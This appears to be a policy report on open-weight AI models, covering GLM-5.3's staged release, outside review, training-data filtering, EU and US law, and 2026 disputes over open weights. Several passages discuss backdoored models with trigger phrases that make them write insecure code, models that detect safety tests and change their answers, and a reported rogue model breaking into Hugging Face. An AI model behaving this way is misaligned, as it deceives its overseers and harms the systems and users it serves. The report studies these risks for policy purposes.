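Z.AI also reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. It writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by practising in controlled environments, so the company must have expected some improvement.

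GLM-5.2 is an example of why publishers need worst-case tests. Z.AI released its weights on 16 June 2026, and two months later the company's own staff had more than doubled the model's score for writing attacks by training the same base further. An outside group without Z.AI's tools might have achieved less, but anyone who judged GLM-5.2 only by its scores at release would have badly underestimated what a skilled team could do with it.

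Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights after the delay, but does not report in the model card what the two-week review tested, what the partners found or whether anything changed because of it. Z.AI fixed the length of the delay in advance, so it had probably already decided to publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

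A delay can still do some good. Z.AI says its models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Two weeks gives a maintainer time to repair an urgent flaw before attackers can use the same model to find it, but is much too short for every hospital and small business to install the repair.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release. Z.AI helped write the framework, so it was praising its own conduct, nearly three months after the release. The case would support the framework better if Z.AI had published the review's results and said what finding would have led it to keep the weights private.

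### Who could have stopped either release

OpenAI's advisory group could have found gpt-oss too dangerous, and the company's managers could have cancelled the release for any reason. METR, SecureBio and Kang could criticise the tests but could not prevent publication. The available accounts of GLM-5.3 give the security partners no veto either. Outsiders had some say in how both companies tested their models, but neither company describes any outsider who could have blocked release. Any legal duty to test a model is separate from these arrangements.

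The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI released the weights. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software. The assessment was useful to anyone deciding whether to run the model, but it came too late to affect the release, and Z.AI could no longer withdraw the model.

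The licence makes no difference to safety review before release, because it gives people rights only once a model is public. Wider control of the project would not necessarily make the decision to release safer, since a committee of enthusiasts might be keener to publish than a cautious company. An outside reviewer with the power to delay a release would be a more direct protection than more contributors.

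### What outsiders can find after a release

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI coding agent but worries that someone has tampered with it so that a certain phrase makes it write insecure code. How much the bank's security team can discover depends on what the developer has published.

If the agent's code is public, the team can read it to see which commands the agent may run, which files it may open and where it sends the bank's data. This works well for Codex CLI, for example, but the code reveals almost nothing about the model that decides which commands to run.

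With the weights, the team can run the model privately, try as many phrases as it likes, and examine the model's internal activity. A company that hosts a model can see and limit such tests. Even with the weights, the team can't try every possible phrase, so it can't prove that there is no trap.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, put models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of recognising the test and adjusting its answers, and Z.AI's GLM 5.1 scored 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. A good result may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. A company's tests before release have the same weakness, but once the weights are public, other people can try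 to design better tests.

If the training data is public too, the team can search it for the phrase and for insecure code that someone might have paired with it. The team could still miss well-disguised poisoned documents among billions of others. But if it found suspicious documents, it could train one model with those documents and one without to see whether they caused the behaviour.

The experiment in which researchers added new facts to Olmo's training data shows the value of releasing more than a model's weights. With only the finished weights, they could have tested whether Olmo knew a fact, but they could not have observed it learning. The Open Source Initiative argues that the study was possible only because Olmo's developers had released more than the weights. That is true for outsiders, but a company can run the same experiment on its own private model.

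Safety researchers could use this method to study how a model acquires dangerous knowledge or unwanted behavior. It is less useful for checking the most capable models, because very few of their developers publish the training data. Outsiders can examine Olmo very thoroughly, for example, but they have more reason to worry about a model like GLM-5.3.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

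Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, when it already has the dangerous knowledge. They can instead filter hazardous documents out of the training data at the start, so the model learns less dangerous information. Tse and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 and conclude that filtering is one of the most durable protections. Models trained on filtered data were much harder to make dangerous through later training than models given safeguards afterwards, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks.

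Training a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, known as "unlearning", is less reliable. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that it tends to hide the knowledge without removing it, and that a little further training can bring it back.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. They expected gpt-oss to be worse at biology, but it was about as good. They thought this might at least mean an attacker would gain little by quickly training the model on more biology.

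This is weak evidence against filtering, which removes the dangerous parts of a collection. When a collection is only halved, a model can learn the same facts from the half that remains. The studies that Tse and colleagues cite are a better guide to what careful filtering can do, though they don't show that it would work equally well in every field. It probably suits biology better than hacking, since a model that is good at ordinary programming has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Z.AI produced GLM-5.3's gains by training an existing model further, so filtering the original data could not have prevented them on its own.

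Filtering training data also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information later, by connecting the model to a search engine or pasting a hazardous document into a request. A capable model may be able to use what it is given. Researchers don't yet know exactly which texts give a model which abilities, so a developer may remove harmless science and leave something dangerous behind.

Outsiders can test whether a model trained on filtered data lacks some piece of knowledge, but they need the data or a detailed account of it to check the filter itself. The Open Source AI Definition helps because it requires developers to explain how they filtered their data. But a public list of the removed documents would show an attacker what to put back. A developer could reasonably publish the data it kept and let a trusted reviewer examine the rest in private.

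### Whether many readers make software safe

Eric Raymond gave the classic argument for public review in the 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The argument is about programs, and it needs some qualification even there. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, even though anyone could read its code.

The attacker used the name Jia Tan and spent more than two years sending helpful changes to the project's overworked volunteer maintainer. Other accounts, probably part of the same plot, pressed the maintainer to share the work. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions and used it in February 2024 to release one with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers.

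Readers of the public code could easily have missed the backdoor. The attacker disguised the harmful program as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the repository where people normally read the code.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in xz, noticed in March 2024 that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, found the backdoor and reported it publicly on 29 March. The altered version had reached several test editions of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers use.

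Thousands of readers had not made xz safe. Freund, who had the right skills, noticed a delay and could trace it through someone else's code without asking permission. If the code had been secret, he could still have reported the delay, but finding the cause would have been much harder, and the attacker might have been the person who answered his report.

The same investigation would be far harder with a model, because someone who noticed that it responded strangely to a certain phrase could not trace the problem to a particular piece of code, as Freund did with the slow login.

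Outside review is also limited by the time developers have to check reports. The developers of curl paid outsiders who reported genuine security flaws, but ended the payments in January 2026 after the proportion of reports they could confirm fell from over 15% to under 5%. The number of reports they had to read to find one real flaw rose from about seven at 15% to 20 at 5%. Many of the bad reports came from people who had asked an AI system to find a flaw and passed on its answer without checking it. Outsiders may not have found fewer real flaws than before, since the percentages don't measure the total.

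AI can also be a good reviewer, if Z.AI's figure of 2,400 flaws is even roughly right. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help. Because Hugging Face had the weights, no provider could switch the model off. Someone who understands the code must still confirm and repair each flaw, and curl had enough readers but too few people who could do that work.

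### Reading the work and contributing to it

Publication helps review as long as someone has the skill, time and motive to look. Freund needed access to xz's code, and the researchers who studied Olmo needed its data. The benefit is harder to judge for a dangerous model, because an attacker gets the same weights as the reviewer and keeps them. Private access for independent auditors offers much of the benefit with less risk, especially if the auditors may publish their findings without the company's approval. The case for publication is much stronger for training data and ordinary code.

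The right to contribute is less important for finding faults. Freund found the xz backdoor without any authority over the project. Jia Tan could plant it only after becoming a trusted contributor. Excluding outsiders would not necessarily make a project safer, since a company's own employee could also plant a backdoor and fewer people might be in a position to notice. Xz was also vulnerable because it had too few maintainers. More regular contributors could have shared the work and questioned a suspicious release.

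A project can therefore use GitHub's new limits to refuse outside code and still benefit from outside review, as long as it publishes its code promptly and gives people like Freund a way to report problems. Refusing outside code may do more harm later, because people often learn to spot a program's subtle faults by spending years fixing simpler ones.

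## Legal duties of those who publish and modify

No outsider could have stopped OpenAI or Z.AI from publishing a model, but publishers do have legal duties. In the European Union, an open-source licence can remove some of them. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the exemptions depend mostly on the licence and on what the developer has published. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, a publisher's duties depend on who is responsible for the software and whether they make money from it.

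### The AI Act's exemptions

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, as many systems used in hiring and medicine are, or do something the Act bans. Open-source developers must also follow Article 50, which requires them to tell people when they are talking to an AI and to mark AI-generated content. The exemption removes few duties because the Act imposes few on the remaining systems.

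Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain a more useful exemption for developers of open-source general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, explained how it interprets these articles in guidelines in July 2025. Developers who qualify do not have to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators on how they trained and tested the model
- write documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own systems
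- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere

Developers of open-source models still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a summary of their training content. The Commission explains that an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright. This is a good reason to keep those two duties, but it also weakens the case for waiving the technical documentation requirement, since weights reveal just as little about how a developer tested a model.

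To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture, and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a further licence above a certain number of users. Meta's limit of 700 million users therefore disqualifies Llama 4. Apache 2.0 meets these licence terms, so Meta's choice of it for Muse Glimmer may reduce the company's paperwork.

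The guidelines are less clear about banned uses. In one paragraph, the Commission accepts no restrictions on use except those that ensure attribution and redistribution under the same or comparable terms. In a later one, it allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" if they are proportionate to a serious risk and do not unfairly target anyone. BLOOM's licence might be acceptable under the later paragraph, but a regulator would have to decide whether a complete ban on medical advice was proportionate.

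A developer also loses the exemption by making money from access to the model. According to the European Commission, this includes charging for commercial use while letting academics use the model free, and offering the model only on a website that charges users or shows them advertisements. It also includes requiring users to hand over personal data, unless the developer needs it strictly for security. Developers can still sell optional support or premium versions, as long as the model itself stays free. A company can therefore publish weights under Apache 2.0 and sell hosting to users who prefer not to run the model themselves.

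### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

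These models are excluded because the exemption rests on transparency. Publishing a model's weights may give a company enough information to build on it, but does not stop someone from using it in an attack. The Commission also refuses to take a model out of the group because of its safeguards, which makes particular sense for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to recall a model, although copies of published weights would stay in circulation.

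### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Articles 2(12), 53 or 54, so the exemptions and the guidelines on them still apply. Its best-known change delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

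The Omnibus indirectly narrowed the exemption for open-source systems by adding to the list of banned practices, which the exemption has never covered. Since 2 December 2026, developers may not offer a system intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also may not offer a system that foreseeably produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" unless they have taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

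The developer of an openly licensed image generator therefore has to take precautions, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. In a recital, which explains a law without adding duties, the European Parliament and Council accept that the measures they expect after someone gets around the safeguards may depend on how the developer released the system, and they mention open-source releases. But it is unclear whether cheap fine-tuning that removes the refusals counts as a "significant" modification. Publishers would have much less to worry about if it did.

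### The AI Act's test and the OSAID

The AI Act and the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) both use the phrase "open source", but a model can easily meet one test and fail the other.

| | AI Act exemption for models | OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Published | Published |
| **Training code** | Not required | Published under an open licence |
| **Training data** | A public summary, as for every general-purpose model | A detailed description, with lists of available data |
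| **Restrictions on use** | Narrow safety terms may be acceptable | Not allowed |
| **Charging for the model** | Not allowed | Allowed |
| **Systemic risk** | No exemption | Makes no difference |

Mixtral failed the OSAID, but its Apache licence and published weights meet the AI Act's requirements for the exemption. A company that published everything the OSAID requires would still lose the exemption if it charged for the download or if its model was powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

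These differences arise partly because the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wants people to be able to study and rebuild a system, while the EU wanted to spare researchers and small developers some administrative work. Still, the AI Act gives companies no reason to publish the information about training data that the OSI considers essential. A developer who already offers open weights and an open licence gets no further benefit under the Act for also publishing the training code.

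Both tests allow one company to keep complete control of the project. The AI Act does make someone legally responsible for a model, however many people built it. If a collaboration like BigScience places a model on the market, the European Commission would usually treat its coordinator as the provider, the person or body with the legal duties. A company that uploads its model's weights to Hugging Face remains the provider, and Hugging Face does not become one by hosting them.

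### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

The Commission says that people who modify a model also become providers, but only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it says the modification must take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

The hospital supplier that fine-tunes a model to summarise patients' records can work out where it stands. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Suppose the original model has 30 billion weights and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The original training then took

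6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A third of this is 6 × 10²³. If the supplier has 50,000 example summaries of 2,000 tokens each and trains on them once, it uses 100 million tokens, so its fine-tuning takes

6 × 30 billion × 100 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is about 33,000 times below the threshold. The supplier would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to cross it.

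If the supplier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original developer used, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure, which is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

| | Computing power (FLOP) | Training text for this model |
|---|---|---|
| **Original training** | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 10 trillion tokens |
| **Normal threshold** | 6 × 10²³ | 3.3 trillion tokens |
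| **Threshold if the original figure is unknown** | 3.3 × 10²² | 185 billion tokens |
| **The supplier's fine-tuning** | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 100 million tokens |

In this example, the developer's silence makes the threshold 18 times lower. The supplier is still far below it, but a company that retrains models on a large scale might not be.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. They can also claim the open-source exemption if they meet its conditions. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, and its provider has to notify the Commission.

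The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold in 2025. This is good for small firms, which could hardly document a model they did not train. But computing power is a poor measure of how much danger a modification adds. Someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals might greatly increase the risk with a tiny fraction of the computing power that trained it. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that person as a provider, but it has not explained when it would.

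The supplier may have heavier duties because of what it sells. When it builds the model into a product for hospitals, it becomes the provider of an AI system. If the product is high-risk, the supplier must meet the full requirements for high-risk systems, no matter how little it changed the weights. Paul Weiss notes that under draft Commission guidelines, a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system by configuring a general-purpose model for a high-risk use.

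The supplier will then need information from the model's developer, and Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on what information and help the developer will provide. It exempts people who publish free and open-source tools, but not those who publish general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could sign such agreements with everyone who downloads its weights, or how a small supplier could make a large developer sign one.

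A developer can avoid being the provider in the EU by clearly excluding all use there. If a supplier builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the supplier becomes the provider of the whole model and may lack the information to meet a provider's duties. Meta's terms for Llama 4 probably do not exclude enough use for Meta to avoid being the provider, because they still allow people in the EU to use products built on the model.

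### One library under the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act's model rules apply to a developer whether or not it accepts outside contributions. Control matters more under the Cyber Resilience Act. In draft guidance, the Commission linked responsibility for an open-source project to whoever publishes it and controls its decisions, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The right to merge changes into the code does not by itself make someone responsible. The Commission's final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding but will influence how national authorities apply the law.

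The Act separates manufacturers, who supply software commercially, from "open-source software stewards". DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation is the obvious example, but a company can also be a steward if it supports a project without making money from it. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

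Suppose a company publishes a free, openly licensed library that loads a model's weights and runs the model, and the company earns money from related services. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, under the draft guidance, free software can still count as commercial if its owner earns money this way, or if users must provide personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility with other products. The company is therefore probably a manufacturer. If it gives the library to a foundation that supports the project and sells nothing, the foundation is a steward.

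| | As the company's product | As the foundation's project |
|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Assess the security risks and meet the Act's security requirements | Have a documented policy that encourages secure development |
| **Documentation** | Technical file, list of components, declaration of conformity and CE mark | The policy itself, with no CE mark |
| **After release** | Fix flaws and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years | Have a policy for handling flaws effectively |
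| **Exploited flaws** | Report them | Report them, as far as the foundation is involved in development |
| **Severe security incidents** | Report them | Report those that affect systems it provides for developing the library |
| **Authorities** | Cooperate, and correct or withdraw an unsafe product | Cooperate, and supply the policy on request |
| **Maximum fine** | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

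Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) sets out the reporting timetable. If the company becomes reasonably certain at noon on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its library, it must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller notification by noon on Thursday. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. After a severe incident, such as a break-in that compromises the library's security, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The company sends each report to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team through one website, and must also tell affected users.

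The foundation's reporting duties began on the same date, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*, but it has far less to do. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* says that stewards may not put the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules, on the software they support. According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, stewards also face no administrative fines, so the authorities will have to rely mostly on persuasion. The exemption is reasonable for a foundation that earns nothing from the software, since fines could drive it to stop supporting a library that thousands of companies use.

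If the company gives the library away but continues to sell a product that contains it, the company is still the manufacturer of that product and keeps its duties. It must check that the library is safe to include, and so must every other company that builds the library into a commercial product.

These rules treat goose and Codex CLI differently, although both have the Apache licence. OpenAI is probably a manufacturer because it sells access to the models Codex normally calls, even though it gives Codex itself away. The foundation behind goose is probably a steward. Neither the licence nor the ban on pull requests determines this, since a company that accepted outside code for a commercial program would also be a manufacturer.

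From December 2027, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in someone else's component to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. A bank's software supplier that repaired a flaw in Codex would have to offer OpenAI the code, but OpenAI would not have to accept it. OpenAI will therefore need a way to receive fixes from outsiders, even if it continues to refuse pull requests.

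The Act clearly covers inference libraries and coding agents, but whether it covers weights is less certain. It defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers that do nothing until a program loads them. A product that includes both code and weights would be covered, so the uncertainty matters mainly to people who publish weights alone.

### Liability for defective software

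The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people harmed by software, including AI, a simple way to claim compensation. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act set duties for publishers but do not provide this. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. People can claim for injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use for work.

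The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's free library into a product and a flaw in the library injures someone, the injured person can claim against the company but not the volunteer.

This division is sensible because the company chose the library and earns money from the product. But people who download free software and run it themselves may have nobody to claim against under the directive. National negligence law might help them, though they would have to prove that the publisher was at fault.

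The law is less clear about companies that give away their weights. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking personal data for most purposes other than security or compatibility. Meta charges nothing for Muse Glimmer, but it is a business and expects some benefit from publishing the weights. Courts will have to decide whether that makes the supply commercial. A disclaimer in the licence will not settle the matter, because under the directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

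### California and New York

In the United States, the two main state laws on advanced AI have no exemption for open source. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model before releasing it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

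The law counts a model as deployed once its developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as opening a hosted service. The one provision that takes account of publication requires large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft, which implies that they may release weights if they choose. The computing threshold applies to the computing power a developer itself used, so a hospital supplier would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a very large model.

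New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers of frontier models whether or not they publish the weights. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Few open-weight developers have to comply with SB 53 at present. Chae and colleagues conclude that it does not apply to most open-weight models, because only a few models, all closed, are known or expected to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is again an imperfect measure of danger, because a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would fall outside both laws if its developer had trained it efficiently enough.

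Neither law gives an injured person a right to sue. The state's attorney general enforces each one. Private claimants have to rely on ordinary law, and American courts have not settled whether that law treats software as a product. The documents that developers publish could still be useful evidence in a private suit.

### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a patient in Lyon takes a dangerous overdose because a pharmacy's program read micrograms as milligrams. The program runs a modified open-weight model. A company trained the original, a university fine-tuned it on prescriptions, and a volunteer compressed the result. A software firm then built the compressed copy into the program and sold it to the pharmacy.

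Under the Product Liability Directive, the patient has to prove that the program was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. They can claim against the software firm without finding out who introduced the fault. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose evidence. The court can presume a defect if the firm refuses, or if the program obviously malfunctioned, for example by multiplying a dose by a thousand. In especially complex cases, the patient may only have to show that a defect or its link to the harm was likely.

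The patient's position is much weaker if the firm is bankrupt, or if the pharmacy's own staff downloaded the model and set it up. The patient may then need to show that someone earlier in the supply chain was at fault. The software firm has the same problem if it pays the patient and wants to recover the money. Somebody has to find out whether the original model already confused the units, whether the university's examples contained the error, or whether compression made the model less accurate.

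Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had cards with any fields about safety. The cards often warned in general terms that a model might produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested it or when it failed. More popular models did not have noticeably fuller cards. The amount of safety information depended mainly on the developer. Meta and Google generally provided more than Alibaba did for Qwen.

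Actual coverage may be worse than some of their figures suggest. They measured coverage by searching for keywords, and counted 256 cards as mentioning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But their search terms for this group included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only praised a model's coding capabilities would have qualified. A keyword match also doesn't show whether the information near it is useful.

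Chae and colleagues are most concerned about gaps in the record of how a model was made. Developers often train a model on another model's outputs, or use another model to grade its answers, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. The new model may reproduce the older one's habits and mistakes without containing any of its weights. In the pharmacy case, the university might have used a commercial chatbot to write its example prescriptions. If the chatbot got the units wrong, an investigator who read only the model cards would probably never find out.

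The AI Act's open-source exemption makes it harder for companies that build on a model to get information about it. Developers who qualify need only publish basic information on the model's architecture and use, while developers of open-weight models that don't qualify, such as Llama 4, have to document them for the companies that build on them. Firms that use free weights often have no contract, account manager or support line through which to ask for more.

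Chae and colleagues propose a longer "safety card" for published models. Developers would name the exact version they started from, any other models that had influenced it, and the source of the feedback they used in training. They would report how often the model refused harmful requests, including when a user rephrased them or approached the subject gradually. Anyone who modified the model would have to replace or update the card, because the earlier safety results might no longer apply. The card also asks whether the developer repeated the safety tests after changing the model. An honest answer from the volunteer would help the patient's lawyers.

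One objection is that compulsory disclosures often produce documents that nobody reads, as happened with privacy notices. Chae and colleagues answer that the readers of model cards are mostly developers, who understand them better than consumers understand privacy notices. That is fair, but the proposed card runs to several pages, and they have not tested whether people would complete it or whether it would help trace a fault. Developers would also be reporting on themselves, and a company might hesitate to list every known weakness in a document that an injured person could later use against it.

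A large company has the resources to fill in the card and keep the records that support it. The volunteer in the pharmacy case has no legal duty to do either, and may have published the compressed copy under a pseudonym. Hugging Face and other hosting sites could require uploaders to state at least the name and version of the original model, which would give investigators a starting point.

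## Government policy on releasing weights

Most of these legal duties start once a company has decided to publish a model, but governments can also try to influence that decision. They can promote open weights, for example by paying for the computing power researchers need to use them. They can restrict open weights by stopping a release or by keeping their own citizens from using certain models. They can also let developers publish only if they meet certain conditions, such as passing a safety test.

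A government can't easily correct a bad decision about releasing weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. If officials wait for proof of serious harm, the model that caused it will already be on thousands of computers. Restricting releases early may mean losing useful research and cheaper products, and developers in other countries may publish similar models anyway.

### American policy before Kimi K3

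President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of published weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted the public and reported in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence on their risks and be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

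Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, went further and promoted open models. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* explains that the plan assigned NTIA to bring people together to get smaller businesses using open models. The plan also recommended giving academics and startups more access to computing power, software and data. It let developers decide whether to publish their models.

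In the same year, however, the Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese companies' open models, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

### The dispute of July 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The directive showed how suddenly the government could act against a model, though it did not concern open weights.

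Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with advanced coding skills. Reports followed that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of such models. By 22 July, a White House official had accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5, meaning that it trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. The administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers over the alleged theft, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

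On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill was unveiled after a rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. That model was closed, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself, so the incident gives supporters of open weights a strong example.

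In Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, 25 companies and groups asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the French company Mistral. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

Early and later reports differ on whether OpenAI signed the letter because it signed after the letter came out. On the afternoon of 24 July, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, correctly reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, also calls OpenAI "a later signer". By 3 August,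 Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

OpenAI and Google, two of the three missing companies, had signed within ten days. Constantin had described the three as those with the most to gain from a crackdown on open weights, which may be true. But OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models and keep their best ones closed, so they lose little by supporting other companies' freedom to publish.

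### The signatories' case

The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. A customer can also keep its data on its own machines and avoid depending on one provider. In November, two House committees already investigating Chinese models reached much the same conclusion about why companies choose those models, so there is little dispute about this part of the case.

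On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. But this doesn't show that publishing a given model helps defenders more than attackers, and the letter contains no evidence on that question. Which side gains more probably depends on the model, as the two-week delay of GLM-5.3 suggests.

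The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, which they credit with a "shared foundation of knowledge". The comparison makes open weights seem more collaborative than they are, because programmers built that foundation by sending changes back to common projects, while people who fine-tune a model mostly keep separate copies. The signatories want the government to invest in shared datasets and tools, but they don't commit to publishing their own training data.

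The signatories ask lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from theft. Developers often use one model's outputs to improve or test another, and a broad ban would affect many who have done nothing wrong. They therefore want narrower legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying. This is reasonable, although some signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, and several others earn money by hosting or adapting them.

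### The case against relying on Chinese weights

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China made the fullest case for the other side. They had begun investigating in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They later questioned the delivery company DoorDash, which had signed the July letter. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

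The committees compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone networks. Congress was warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

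They are right about tracing, as the gaps in model cards show. But a company can run downloaded weights with no connection to the developer, unlike network equipment, which its supplier can maintain remotely for years. The danger is more likely to be a behaviour hidden in the weights during training, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss such behaviour.

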